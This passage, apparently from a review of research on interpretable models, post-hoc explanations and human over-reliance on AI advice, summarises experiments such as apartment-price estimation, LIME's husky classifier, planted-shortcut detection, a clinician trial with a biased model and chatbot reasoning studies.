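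The pneumonia project partly supports Rudin's case on accuracy. Plain logistic regression did much worse than a network on one dataset, but the model made of curves matched or beat less readable models on the other. Her case is weaker for images, where she accepts that neural networks brought major gains, although she thinks designers can build some readability into them. Rudin also expects readable models to help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, which needs to be tested in experiments on people.

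### The apartment-price experiments

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, with its coefficients (the weights in its formula) either shown or hidden. The researchers chose the flats and coefficients so that both models gave the same prediction for each flat, rounded to the nearest $100,000, and only the presentation differed between the groups with a model.

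The two-feature model was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants practised on ten flats and learned what each had sold for. Then, for each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The researchers invented the last flat as a trap, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same flat would come to $816,000. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat, but the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Anyone who could see the coefficients could have worked this out.

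People who saw the two coefficients were the best at predicting the model's output, as the researchers expected. But on the ten ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. The model was more accurate on average than the people using it, so they would have done better to copy it.

On the trap flat, people who saw coefficients corrected the model less than people who did not, and so made worse estimates. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation judging by the test statistics. The flat before it was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price better than those with one, and among those with a model, the ones who saw coefficients did worse.

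New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to typical American levels. The results were similar, and the gap on the trap flat grew to about a third of a standard deviation.

### Why the coefficients got in the way

The researchers suspected two causes. One was information overload, because people busy with the coefficients might not notice that the flat was strange. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who understood the model well had just predicted a high price for the trap flat, and that prediction was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

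In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the price of every flat before they heard about any model, then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's error on the trap flat as well as people who didn't see them. Either of two differences could explain the change. Participants had already examined each flat without distraction, and the number on their screen was now their own first estimate.

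The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated the two causes better. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. They all saw the two-feature model and two trap flats, the second of which had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. Half the participants read in a red message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account.

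As before, people who saw the coefficients but not the message corrected less than people who saw neither, by slightly more than a third of a standard deviation. With the message, people corrected more on average. The gap between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't fell to zero for the larger trap flat. It fell by about half for the smaller one, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

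These results fit information overload. The coefficients distracted people from the flat's odd layout, and a reminder to look at it largely undid the harm. But the results are not conclusive, because the reminder also told people what to do about the layout, and that advice might have narrowed the gap between the groups whatever its cause. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. This also suggests overload, though the researchers noticed the pattern only afterwards.

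Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately crude model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people without revealing the rule. Those who also saw accuracy figures, charts and profiles of similar candidates accepted 89.3 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 75.3 percent for people who saw less. The extra information was accurate, but far less useful than a sentence stating the rule would have been. It overloaded people and also misled them by giving the impression that the model used grades and test scores.

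Showing people how a system reached its advice can also make the advice more persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of them also saw the separate verdicts the system gave from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This group rejected right advice less often than the others (25.3 percent of the time, against 30.2 percent) but accepted wrong advice more often (64.2 percent against 58.1 percent). Because the advice was usually right, they made about two percentage points more correct decisions overall, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing the two verdicts made people more inclined to accept the advice when the verdicts agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. The researchers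 had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be right.

Readable models might still help if they made people more willing to use a good model, but the evidence for that is also weak. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports an experiment with 280 people. Showing charts of how each feature contributed to a readable model's output modestly increased the share of people who chose to use the model, but the increase was not statistically significant.

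### Models that name what they detect

Concept bottleneck models give users something easier to check against a single case than a coefficient. A neural network first detects which of a short list of human concepts are present in the input, such as "striped chest" or "white throat" in a photograph of a bird. A simple formula then predicts the species from those concepts alone. If the network misses a striped chest, a user who can see the stripes can mark that concept as present, and the formula recalculates the prediction.

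The first user studies of models that explain their predictions using concepts were small. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested these models with 12 people trained in dermatology, who diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay people, who played blackjack. Participants agreed with the models more often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, and they sometimes trusted a model when they should not have.

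*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger studies with 705 people in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table gives the share of correct answers.

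| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer, and the further gains from seeing concepts were too small to be statistically significant. The concepts seemed more useful when the model's answer was wrong. On those emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the answer. That difference was barely statistically significant, and the sparrow study did not reproduce it.

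The named concepts were sometimes wrong, and people who could change them left most of the wrong ones as they were, even when the concept was a plainly visible marking on a bird. They changed 22 percent of the wrong concepts in the email study and 33 percent in the sparrow study, compared with 9 and 5 percent of the right ones. More than a third of these people never changed any concept.

In the sparrow study, people were right on 88 percent of the items where they changed a concept and 79 percent of the others. But more attentive people may simply have made more changes, and in the email study changing concepts made no difference to accuracy. Bogani and colleagues think the method works best when a task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to identify. Whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion than whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

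A wrong concept can also make people less likely to accept a correct answer. Bogani and colleagues analyzed responses to sparrow photographs that the model had classified correctly. Among people who could see the concepts but not change them, each wrong concept reduced the odds of accepting the answer by about 28 percent. There was no such drop among people who could change the concepts. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. The 28 percent figure on its own could be due to chance, although the difference between the two groups was narrowly significant. If the effect is real, seeing a mistake in the first step makes people rely too little on the second. This is understandable, because a person who sees that the model got the bird's chest wrong has some reason to doubt its classification of the species.

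### Inspecting a model and judging a case

The pneumonia team was examining the model before any patient depended on it, and its members could consider one rule at a time, take a strange one to specialists and wait for an answer. The participants in the apartment experiments, by contrast, had to price the flat in front of them. To correct the model, they had to notice the odd layout, realise that the formula could not allow for it and decide how much to take off.

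Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues designed the trap flat by reading their own model's coefficients and seeing that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. The figure of $350,000 per bathroom helped researchers who were looking for a weakness to find one, but it didn't help lay people who were trying to price a flat, and it may have distracted them.

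The evidence that inspecting a model helps people find its mistakes is weaker than the evidence that seeing coefficients can hinder them. The apartment experiments randomly assigned thousands of people to groups, whereas the pneumonia project is a single case with no comparison group. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. A wrong rule that matched their expectations might have gone unnoticed, and the team did overlook the patterns for lung disease and chest pain. However, the apartment experiments used one simple model and no professional valuers, and the researchers warn that experts or other kinds of model could give different results.

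A readable model can also be too large to inspect in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same readable type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study one by one, so for each of three patients they presented the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. A doctor who reads such a list is again judging a single case, and will not see a bad rule that matters only for other patients.

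A hospital or bank can still have specialists read a model before anyone relies on it, without showing every coefficient to the staff who use it each day. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the coefficients until a user asks for them and having software flag unusual cases.

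## Can an explanation reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing?

A hospital that buys a neural network for reading X-rays can't go through its rules one at a time, as the pneumonia team did with its model. It can instead use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward. People use such explanations partly to look for shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. For example, researchers discovered that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray. An accuracy test on X-rays from the same source won't expose this fault, because the shortcut works on them too.

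### How the main methods work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which can explain any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", the software takes these steps:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the network's output for every copy.
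3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the network's output from the patches still visible, using only a handful of patches.
5. It displays the patches that count most towards "wolf".

The fit in step 4 minimises the total, over all the copies, of

closeness × (network's output − simple formula's output)²

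The bank's small network from earlier scores an applicant's risk at 0.8 if she has both missed a payment and changed jobs, at 0.2 if only one is true and at 0.1 if neither is. Suppose LIME explains the score of 0.8, and a copy with one fact switched off counts half as much as the original and a copy with both switched off counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting sum then gives each fact a weight of 0.43. This correctly identifies both facts as important, but it understates the effect of switching off either one, which would lower the score by 0.6, because a plain sum can't represent two facts that act in combination.

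Ribeiro and his co-authors recognised this limit and a second one. If a model labels photographs "retro" for their sepia tint, no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image.

LIME is a form of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Gradient maps are another form. They show the slope of the output for each pixel, which is how much a tiny change to that pixel would alter the output, with the steepest slopes brightest. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes as the picture fades in from black, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

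A concept test starts from an idea a person chooses, such as "hospital tag". The person collects pictures with and without a tag and records the network's internal activations for both. A simple classifier finds the direction that separates the two sets of activations. The test then measures how much the score for a class, such as "arthritis", rises when the activations move a little in that direction. The best-known version is TCAV.

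The remaining method ranks training pictures by their influence on the network's error for one test picture. It estimates how much that error would change if a given training picture had counted for more. If the test picture is an X-ray with a tag, and nearly all the top-ranked training X-rays also have tags, the network probably uses the tag.

### The wolf, the husky and the snow

The best-known success for these methods comes from Ribeiro's original LIME experiments. The team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

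The team then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. The two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students saw the pictures first without explanations and then with LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
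|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy. Almost half the students had already thought of snow, and the two mistakes were strong clues. No group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the students having longer to think.

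A second experiment by the same team is more impressive because the shortcut was accidental. A classifier trained on posts from online discussion groups could tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that it used words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages from elsewhere, the classifier's accuracy was only 57 percent. A version trained without many of these words had a lower accuracy on the original test, 88.6 percent, but a higher accuracy on the web pages, 69 percent.

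Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning compared the two versions' explanations for at most six posts, and were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world. They would have picked the wrong one if they had relied on test scores alone. They didn't need to be warned about "Posting", because anyone can see that the word has nothing to do with religion.

In both experiments, the shortcut was present in the examples people looked at, an explanation could display it, and a person would recognise it as irrelevant. Real shortcuts don't always meet those conditions.

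### Planting a shortcut and trying to find it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious correlation unknown to the user. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

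The team used X-rays of children's hands, which a network sorted into five stages of growth, X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. It planted a shortcut by altering the training pictures of one class. For example, it pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, it added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background.

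To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the tag, the researchers calculated a "spurious score". They took pictures without the tag that the network did not label "pre-puberty", added the tag, and calculated the percentage that the network now labelled "pre-puberty". They called a network spurious if the score was above 85 percent, and normal if it was below 10 percent for every class and all three signals. This gave them a set of networks that they knew to be faulty and a set that they knew to be sound.

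They then compared each gradient map with an ideal map that marked only the planted signal. On their similarity measure, two random images score close to zero, and they treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. When a faulty network received a hand X-ray with a tag, the four kinds of map scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so a person who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. The scores for the blurred background were only 0.13 to 0.21, because blur, like Ribeiro's sepia tint, has no outline to highlight.

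The concept test also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did poorly on the blur. Ranking training examples worked for all three signals, as long as the researchers started from a test picture that contained the signal.

### Why people had to know what to look for

Each method requires a choice that the engineer can't make well unless she already suspects the tag. To see it in a gradient map, she must pick an X-ray that has a tag and ask for the map of the class that the tag predicts. If one X-ray in 100 has a tag, she has an 18 percent chance of finding one among 20 X-rays picked at random. For a concept test, she must think of "hospital tag" as a concept and collect examples of it. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the faulty network's scores did not differ detectably from the sound network's.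 To use a ranking of training examples, she must start with a tagged X-ray and then notice that the top results have tags too.

The researchers also compared maps from faulty and sound networks on hand X-rays without a tag. Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps for the two (a similarity of 0.75). The other three kinds of map were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), so the fault did affect them somewhat. But a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and an engineer with one network has no sound copy to compare it with.

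This test is severe because it assumes that the engineer never sees the signal. A tag on a fifth of all X-rays would soon turn up in any sample, much as "Posting" did. The problem is worst for signals that are rare or hard to see.

The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only half the groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

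| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. That was one point lower than the rating from people who saw only predictions, so the explanations made them a little more doubtful, but only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. People who saw ranked training examples gave the sound model a 3 as well, so that method did not help them tell the two apart. The ratings come from a task with dogs, and medians hide a lot of variation, so they are better evidence that these explanations don't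 reliably reveal a faulty model than that they never help.

### False alarms

An explanation can also lead people to reject a model that works properly. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged hand X-rays to normal networks, which almost never changed their answer because of a tag. The gradient maps highlighted the tag anyway. Their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for dog photographs. An engineer who saw such a map might discard a good network or spend weeks trying to fix a fault that didn't exist. The concept test was less prone to this error.

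One cause is that a gradient map measures how a tiny change in a pixel would affect the score, whereas the engineer wants to know whether the tag changes the model's label. A tag that moves a score from 0.90 to 0.88 has some effect but doesn't change the label. Unfamiliar objects are especially likely to have such small effects. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings so that an emotion-recognition model would rely on them. The explanations located the coughs very well, with an AUC of 0.92. But the explanation for a model trained on the original recordings also gave a cough some importance. The researchers thought this was reasonable, because the model's training data probably contained very few coughs and a cough shifted its scores slightly.

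The method itself can also be a cause. Earlier research had found that methods such as Guided Backpropagation produce nearly the same map whatever the parameters in the network's later layers. Such a map mostly reflects the picture. This may be why Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map on hand X-rays both when the network relied on the tag (0.81) and when it didn't (0.61).

A poor explanation can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which people studied five of a classifier's predictions and then tried to predict its answers for seven new pictures. People shown uninformative explanations were less accurate than people shown none.

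### Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

Some newer methods try to list the features a model may have wrongly learned to rely on, so that the engineer doesn't have to think of them. An early one cut pictures into segments and treated groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo's team tried it, it isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the pictures, and it failed with the stripes and the blur.

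Language models can now help describe in words the shortcuts a classifier may have learned. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) take the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions, use several audio-language models to describe each one, and then use a language model to identify the concepts that recur. If "wind noise" kept appearing in explanations for "dog bark", a person could investigate whether the classifier was relying on the wind.

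*DEXTER* (2025) describes a similar method for pictures that explains a whole class instead of a single prediction. For one network's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled. The researchers also asked 100 crowd workers how well the method's images matched what the classifier responded to. The workers preferred them to a rival method's images, but this does not establish that the images would help people find more faults in a classifier.

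A counterfactual explanation is a picture that software has altered until the classifier changes its answer, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the mouth has changed, the classifier is probably using the right feature, but if the change is unrelated to smiling, it may have learned a shortcut. Such pictures are hard to produce, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The smallest change that fools a network often looks like random noise, which explains nothing. In a useful set, each picture has to change one recognisable thing, and together the pictures have to cover all the features the network uses.

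A person still has to decide which items on the list are shortcuts. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has no bearing on a child's age, but she may be less sure about bone density or the angle of the hand.

### Why a feature score can't settle the question

An engineer who suspects a feature might check its attribution score to see whether the model uses it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this can be no better than guessing for a popular family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP is probably the most widely used method for tables of data.

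SHAP compares a case with a baseline, such as the average applicant, and divides the difference in output among the features. For the bank's network, the baseline could be an applicant who has neither missed a payment nor changed jobs. The applicant's risk score is 0.8 and the baseline's is 0.1, so the difference is 0.7. Adding the missed payment first raises the score by 0.1, and adding it after the new job raises the score by 0.6. SHAP averages the two and gives the missed payment 0.35. The new job also gets 0.35, for a total of 0.7.

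The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, two properties that sound desirable. A method is complete if the scores always add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, in a model whose features don't interact, each feature gets the score it would get if it were the model's only input.

Suppose an applicant earns €30,000 and wants to know whether a higher income would improve her chances of a loan. The proof then runs as follows:

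1. Imagine two models that use only income. Near €30,000, a rise in income increases the approval score in model A and decreases it in model B. Both give this applicant 0.6.
2. Because the models ignore every other feature, linearity means that the score for income is the same as if income were the only input. By completeness, it must equal 0.6 minus the average output over the baseline.
3. The baseline includes people whose incomes are far from €30,000. Changing a model's outputs for those people changes the average without affecting anything near €30,000.
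4. Adjust both models in this way until the average is 0.5. Income now scores +0.1 in both.
5. The applicant sees "+0.1" whichever model the bank uses. Any rule for interpreting the number must give the same answer for A and B, although the truth is opposite.

A rule that correctly recognises model B with probability 70 percent will therefore also mistake model A for B with probability 70 percent. In general, the chance of being right about A can't exceed one minus the chance of being right about B, so the rule is no better than tossing a coin. The same argument applies if A ignores the feature completely and B depends on it, and an engineer who suspects a shortcut needs to tell these two cases apart. The engineer can't conclude from a score of zero that a model ignores a hospital tag, or from a high score that a small change to the tag would matter.

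The proof requires models flexible enough to behave one way near a case and another way far from it. This includes neural networks but not linear models, for which the scores are reliable. The theorem also shows only that misleading pairs of models exist, not that training usually produces them.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods in practice, training ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. They used the attribution scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but nobody could have known in advance which tables those would be. On images, every method did about as well as random guessing. But the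 image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, while a person looking at a heat map sees regions. The image results therefore have less bearing on whether a map can reveal something as large as a hospital tag.

Their alternative is to change the suspected feature many times and watch the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model would be enough to detect reliance on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, as long as the output can't change too abruptly. Adebayo's spurious score is similar, measuring how many answers change when the tag is added. A direct test like this is much stronger evidence than a heat map, but someone has to name the feature first, so explanations may be most useful for suggesting what to test.

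### Heat maps in front of clinicians

A doctor with a patient waiting cannot run such tests. She has the model's advice and perhaps a heat map. American regulators have suggested that explanations could help her notice when a model is wrong.

Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without help, then six with advice from a model. For three of those six, the advice came from a standard model, and for the other three it came from one that the researchers had deliberately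 biased. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant these explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving wrongly and ignore it.

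Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how the models changed that figure.

| | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps appeared to recover about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to make the biased model harmless. Clinicians showed a similar small gain when the standard model came with heat maps, so there is little sign that the heat maps helped them tell good advice from bad.

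Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patient didn't have. The trial was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians who work with X-rays every day might read a heat map better. The trial is still the strongest evidence available on this question, because it had hundreds of professionals, random assignment and faults the researchers had planted.

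Later research has not overturned the result. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed all 51 studies they could find up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and other attribution methods often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was unclear. Explanations that show similar past cases, or name the medical concepts a model has detected, looked more promising, and in several studies they improved both opinions and objective results.

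The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, because one person's view can sway the result. They also excluded 90 papers after reading them in full because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. A hospital choosing a system today has some reason to prefer explanations that show similar cases over heat maps, but shouldn't count on either to reveal a biased model.

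### When an answer is cheaper to check than to work out

Some researchers think explanations have failed in these experiments because they were the wrong kind. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will accept the advice unchecked. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

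Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The suggestion was right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the system's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could catch the mistake.

In small mazes (10 squares by 10) and medium ones (25 by 25), the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In large mazes (50 by 50), which are slow to solve by hand, it reduced over-reliance. Writing the same route out in words ("left, left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

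In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. It also required software that could already locate the mistake. A designer who had such software for X-rays could use it to correct the diagnosis instead of highlighting the error.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) extends the idea into a general theory, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

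Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people working with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In five cases the explanation made the answer easy to verify, for instance by quoting a trusted source for a trivia answer, and in all five the team did better than both. The team did better than both in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's advice and its confidence. Fok and Weld also point out that some studies had seemed to favour explanations because the AI was more accurate than the people. In that situation, anything that makes people accept more of the AI's advice will improve their results, even if they check nothing.

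Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and a few different decisions could weaken the striking pattern. Checking can also prove an explanation wrong without showing that the answer is wrong. If a route goes through a wall, another route to the same exit may exist, so a person who rejects the answer could be under-relying on correct advice.

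The theory does fit the Michigan trial. A doctor can't determine from a heat map over the ribs whether the patient has pneumonia. At best, the map gives her a reason to ignore the model, and she then has to make the diagnosis herself. Many important decisions have the same problem. A judge can't verify at sentencing whether a defendant will reoffend, even with an explanation of how the model reached its prediction.

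Verifying an answer is also a different task from finding out what a model has learned, and Fok and Weld leave debugging and auditing outside their argument. The husky classifier got eight of the ten test pictures right. Someone who checked those eight answers would have correctly accepted them all without discovering that the classifier relied on snow.

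## How often do ordinary users notice that AI advice is wrong?

People often follow wrong AI advice, but how often depends heavily on the situation. In one experiment, people who asked a chatbot for help with reasoning puzzles accepted about 80 percent of its wrong answers. In another, the figure was only 6 percent among people who were sure of their own answer, saw a one-line hint from an AI assistant, and had just watched the assistant fail four times in a row.

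### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried to solve seven short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes some thought. In a classic problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

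The survey page included a chat window connected to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. People could ask it as many questions as they liked or ignore it. For each problem, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It sounded confident in both cases.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no chat window.

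| | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives wrong answers | 31.5% |

People opened the chat for slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of the right answers and 79.8 percent of the wrong ones. People with the assistant were more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it), even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall detectably when they happened to get more wrong answers from it.

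The 80 percent figure overstates how much harm the wrong advice did. People without the assistant got more than half of the problems wrong, and the wrong advice matched the mistake they tended to make. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all problems. If the whole loss came from the 52.8 percent of problems where people opened the chat, accuracy on those problems fell by about 27 points. On that assumption, people followed the assistant's wrong answers about 80 times out of 100, but only about 27 of those times would they have been right without it. The 80 percent figure fits the broad definition of over-reliance, and the 27 percent figure is closer to the strict one, which leaves out mistakes that people would have made anyway.

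### Measuring how well people tell right advice from wrong

Someone who accepts most wrong advice may be bad at recognising it, or may accept almost all advice, right or wrong. Signal detection theory is a statistical method for separating these two explanations. It assumes that how convincing advice seems follows one bell curve for right advice and another for wrong advice. Right advice seems more convincing on average, but the curves overlap. The person accepts any advice that seems more convincing than some threshold.

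A z-score converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. In the first experiment, people accepted 92.7 percent of correct advice, which puts their threshold for accepting advice 1.45 standard deviations below the average for correct advice. They accepted 79.8 percent of wrong advice, which puts the same threshold 0.83 standard deviations below the average for wrong advice. The gap between the two averages is 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62 standard deviations.

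A gap of zero would mean people could not tell right advice from wrong. With a gap of 3 and a threshold halfway between the averages, they would judge about 93 percent of the advice correctly. With a gap of 0.62 and the same threshold, they would accept 62 percent of right advice and 38 percent of wrong advice. The actual threshold was 1.14 standard deviations below the halfway point. These people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and strongly inclined to accept either.

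The same calculation works for the other two experiments. In the second, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a place in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right.

| Experiment and group | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
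| 1: no time limit or pay for accuracy | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 |
| 2: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 |
| 3: no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 |
| 3: pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 |

Every group without a time limit, pay or feedback followed at least 74 percent of the wrong advice, so the high rate in the first experiment was not a fluke. The negative gap under time pressure probably does not mean that people found wrong advice more convincing than right advice. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as incorrect, which may have lowered the figure for right advice, and the difference between the timed and untimed groups could be due to chance.

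Pay and feedback together made people much better at telling right advice from wrong, though they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice, whereas greater suspicion alone would have made them reject more of it. The gap between right and wrong advice roughly quadrupled, while their threshold for accepting advice moved only from 1.00 to 0.81 below the halfway point. Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

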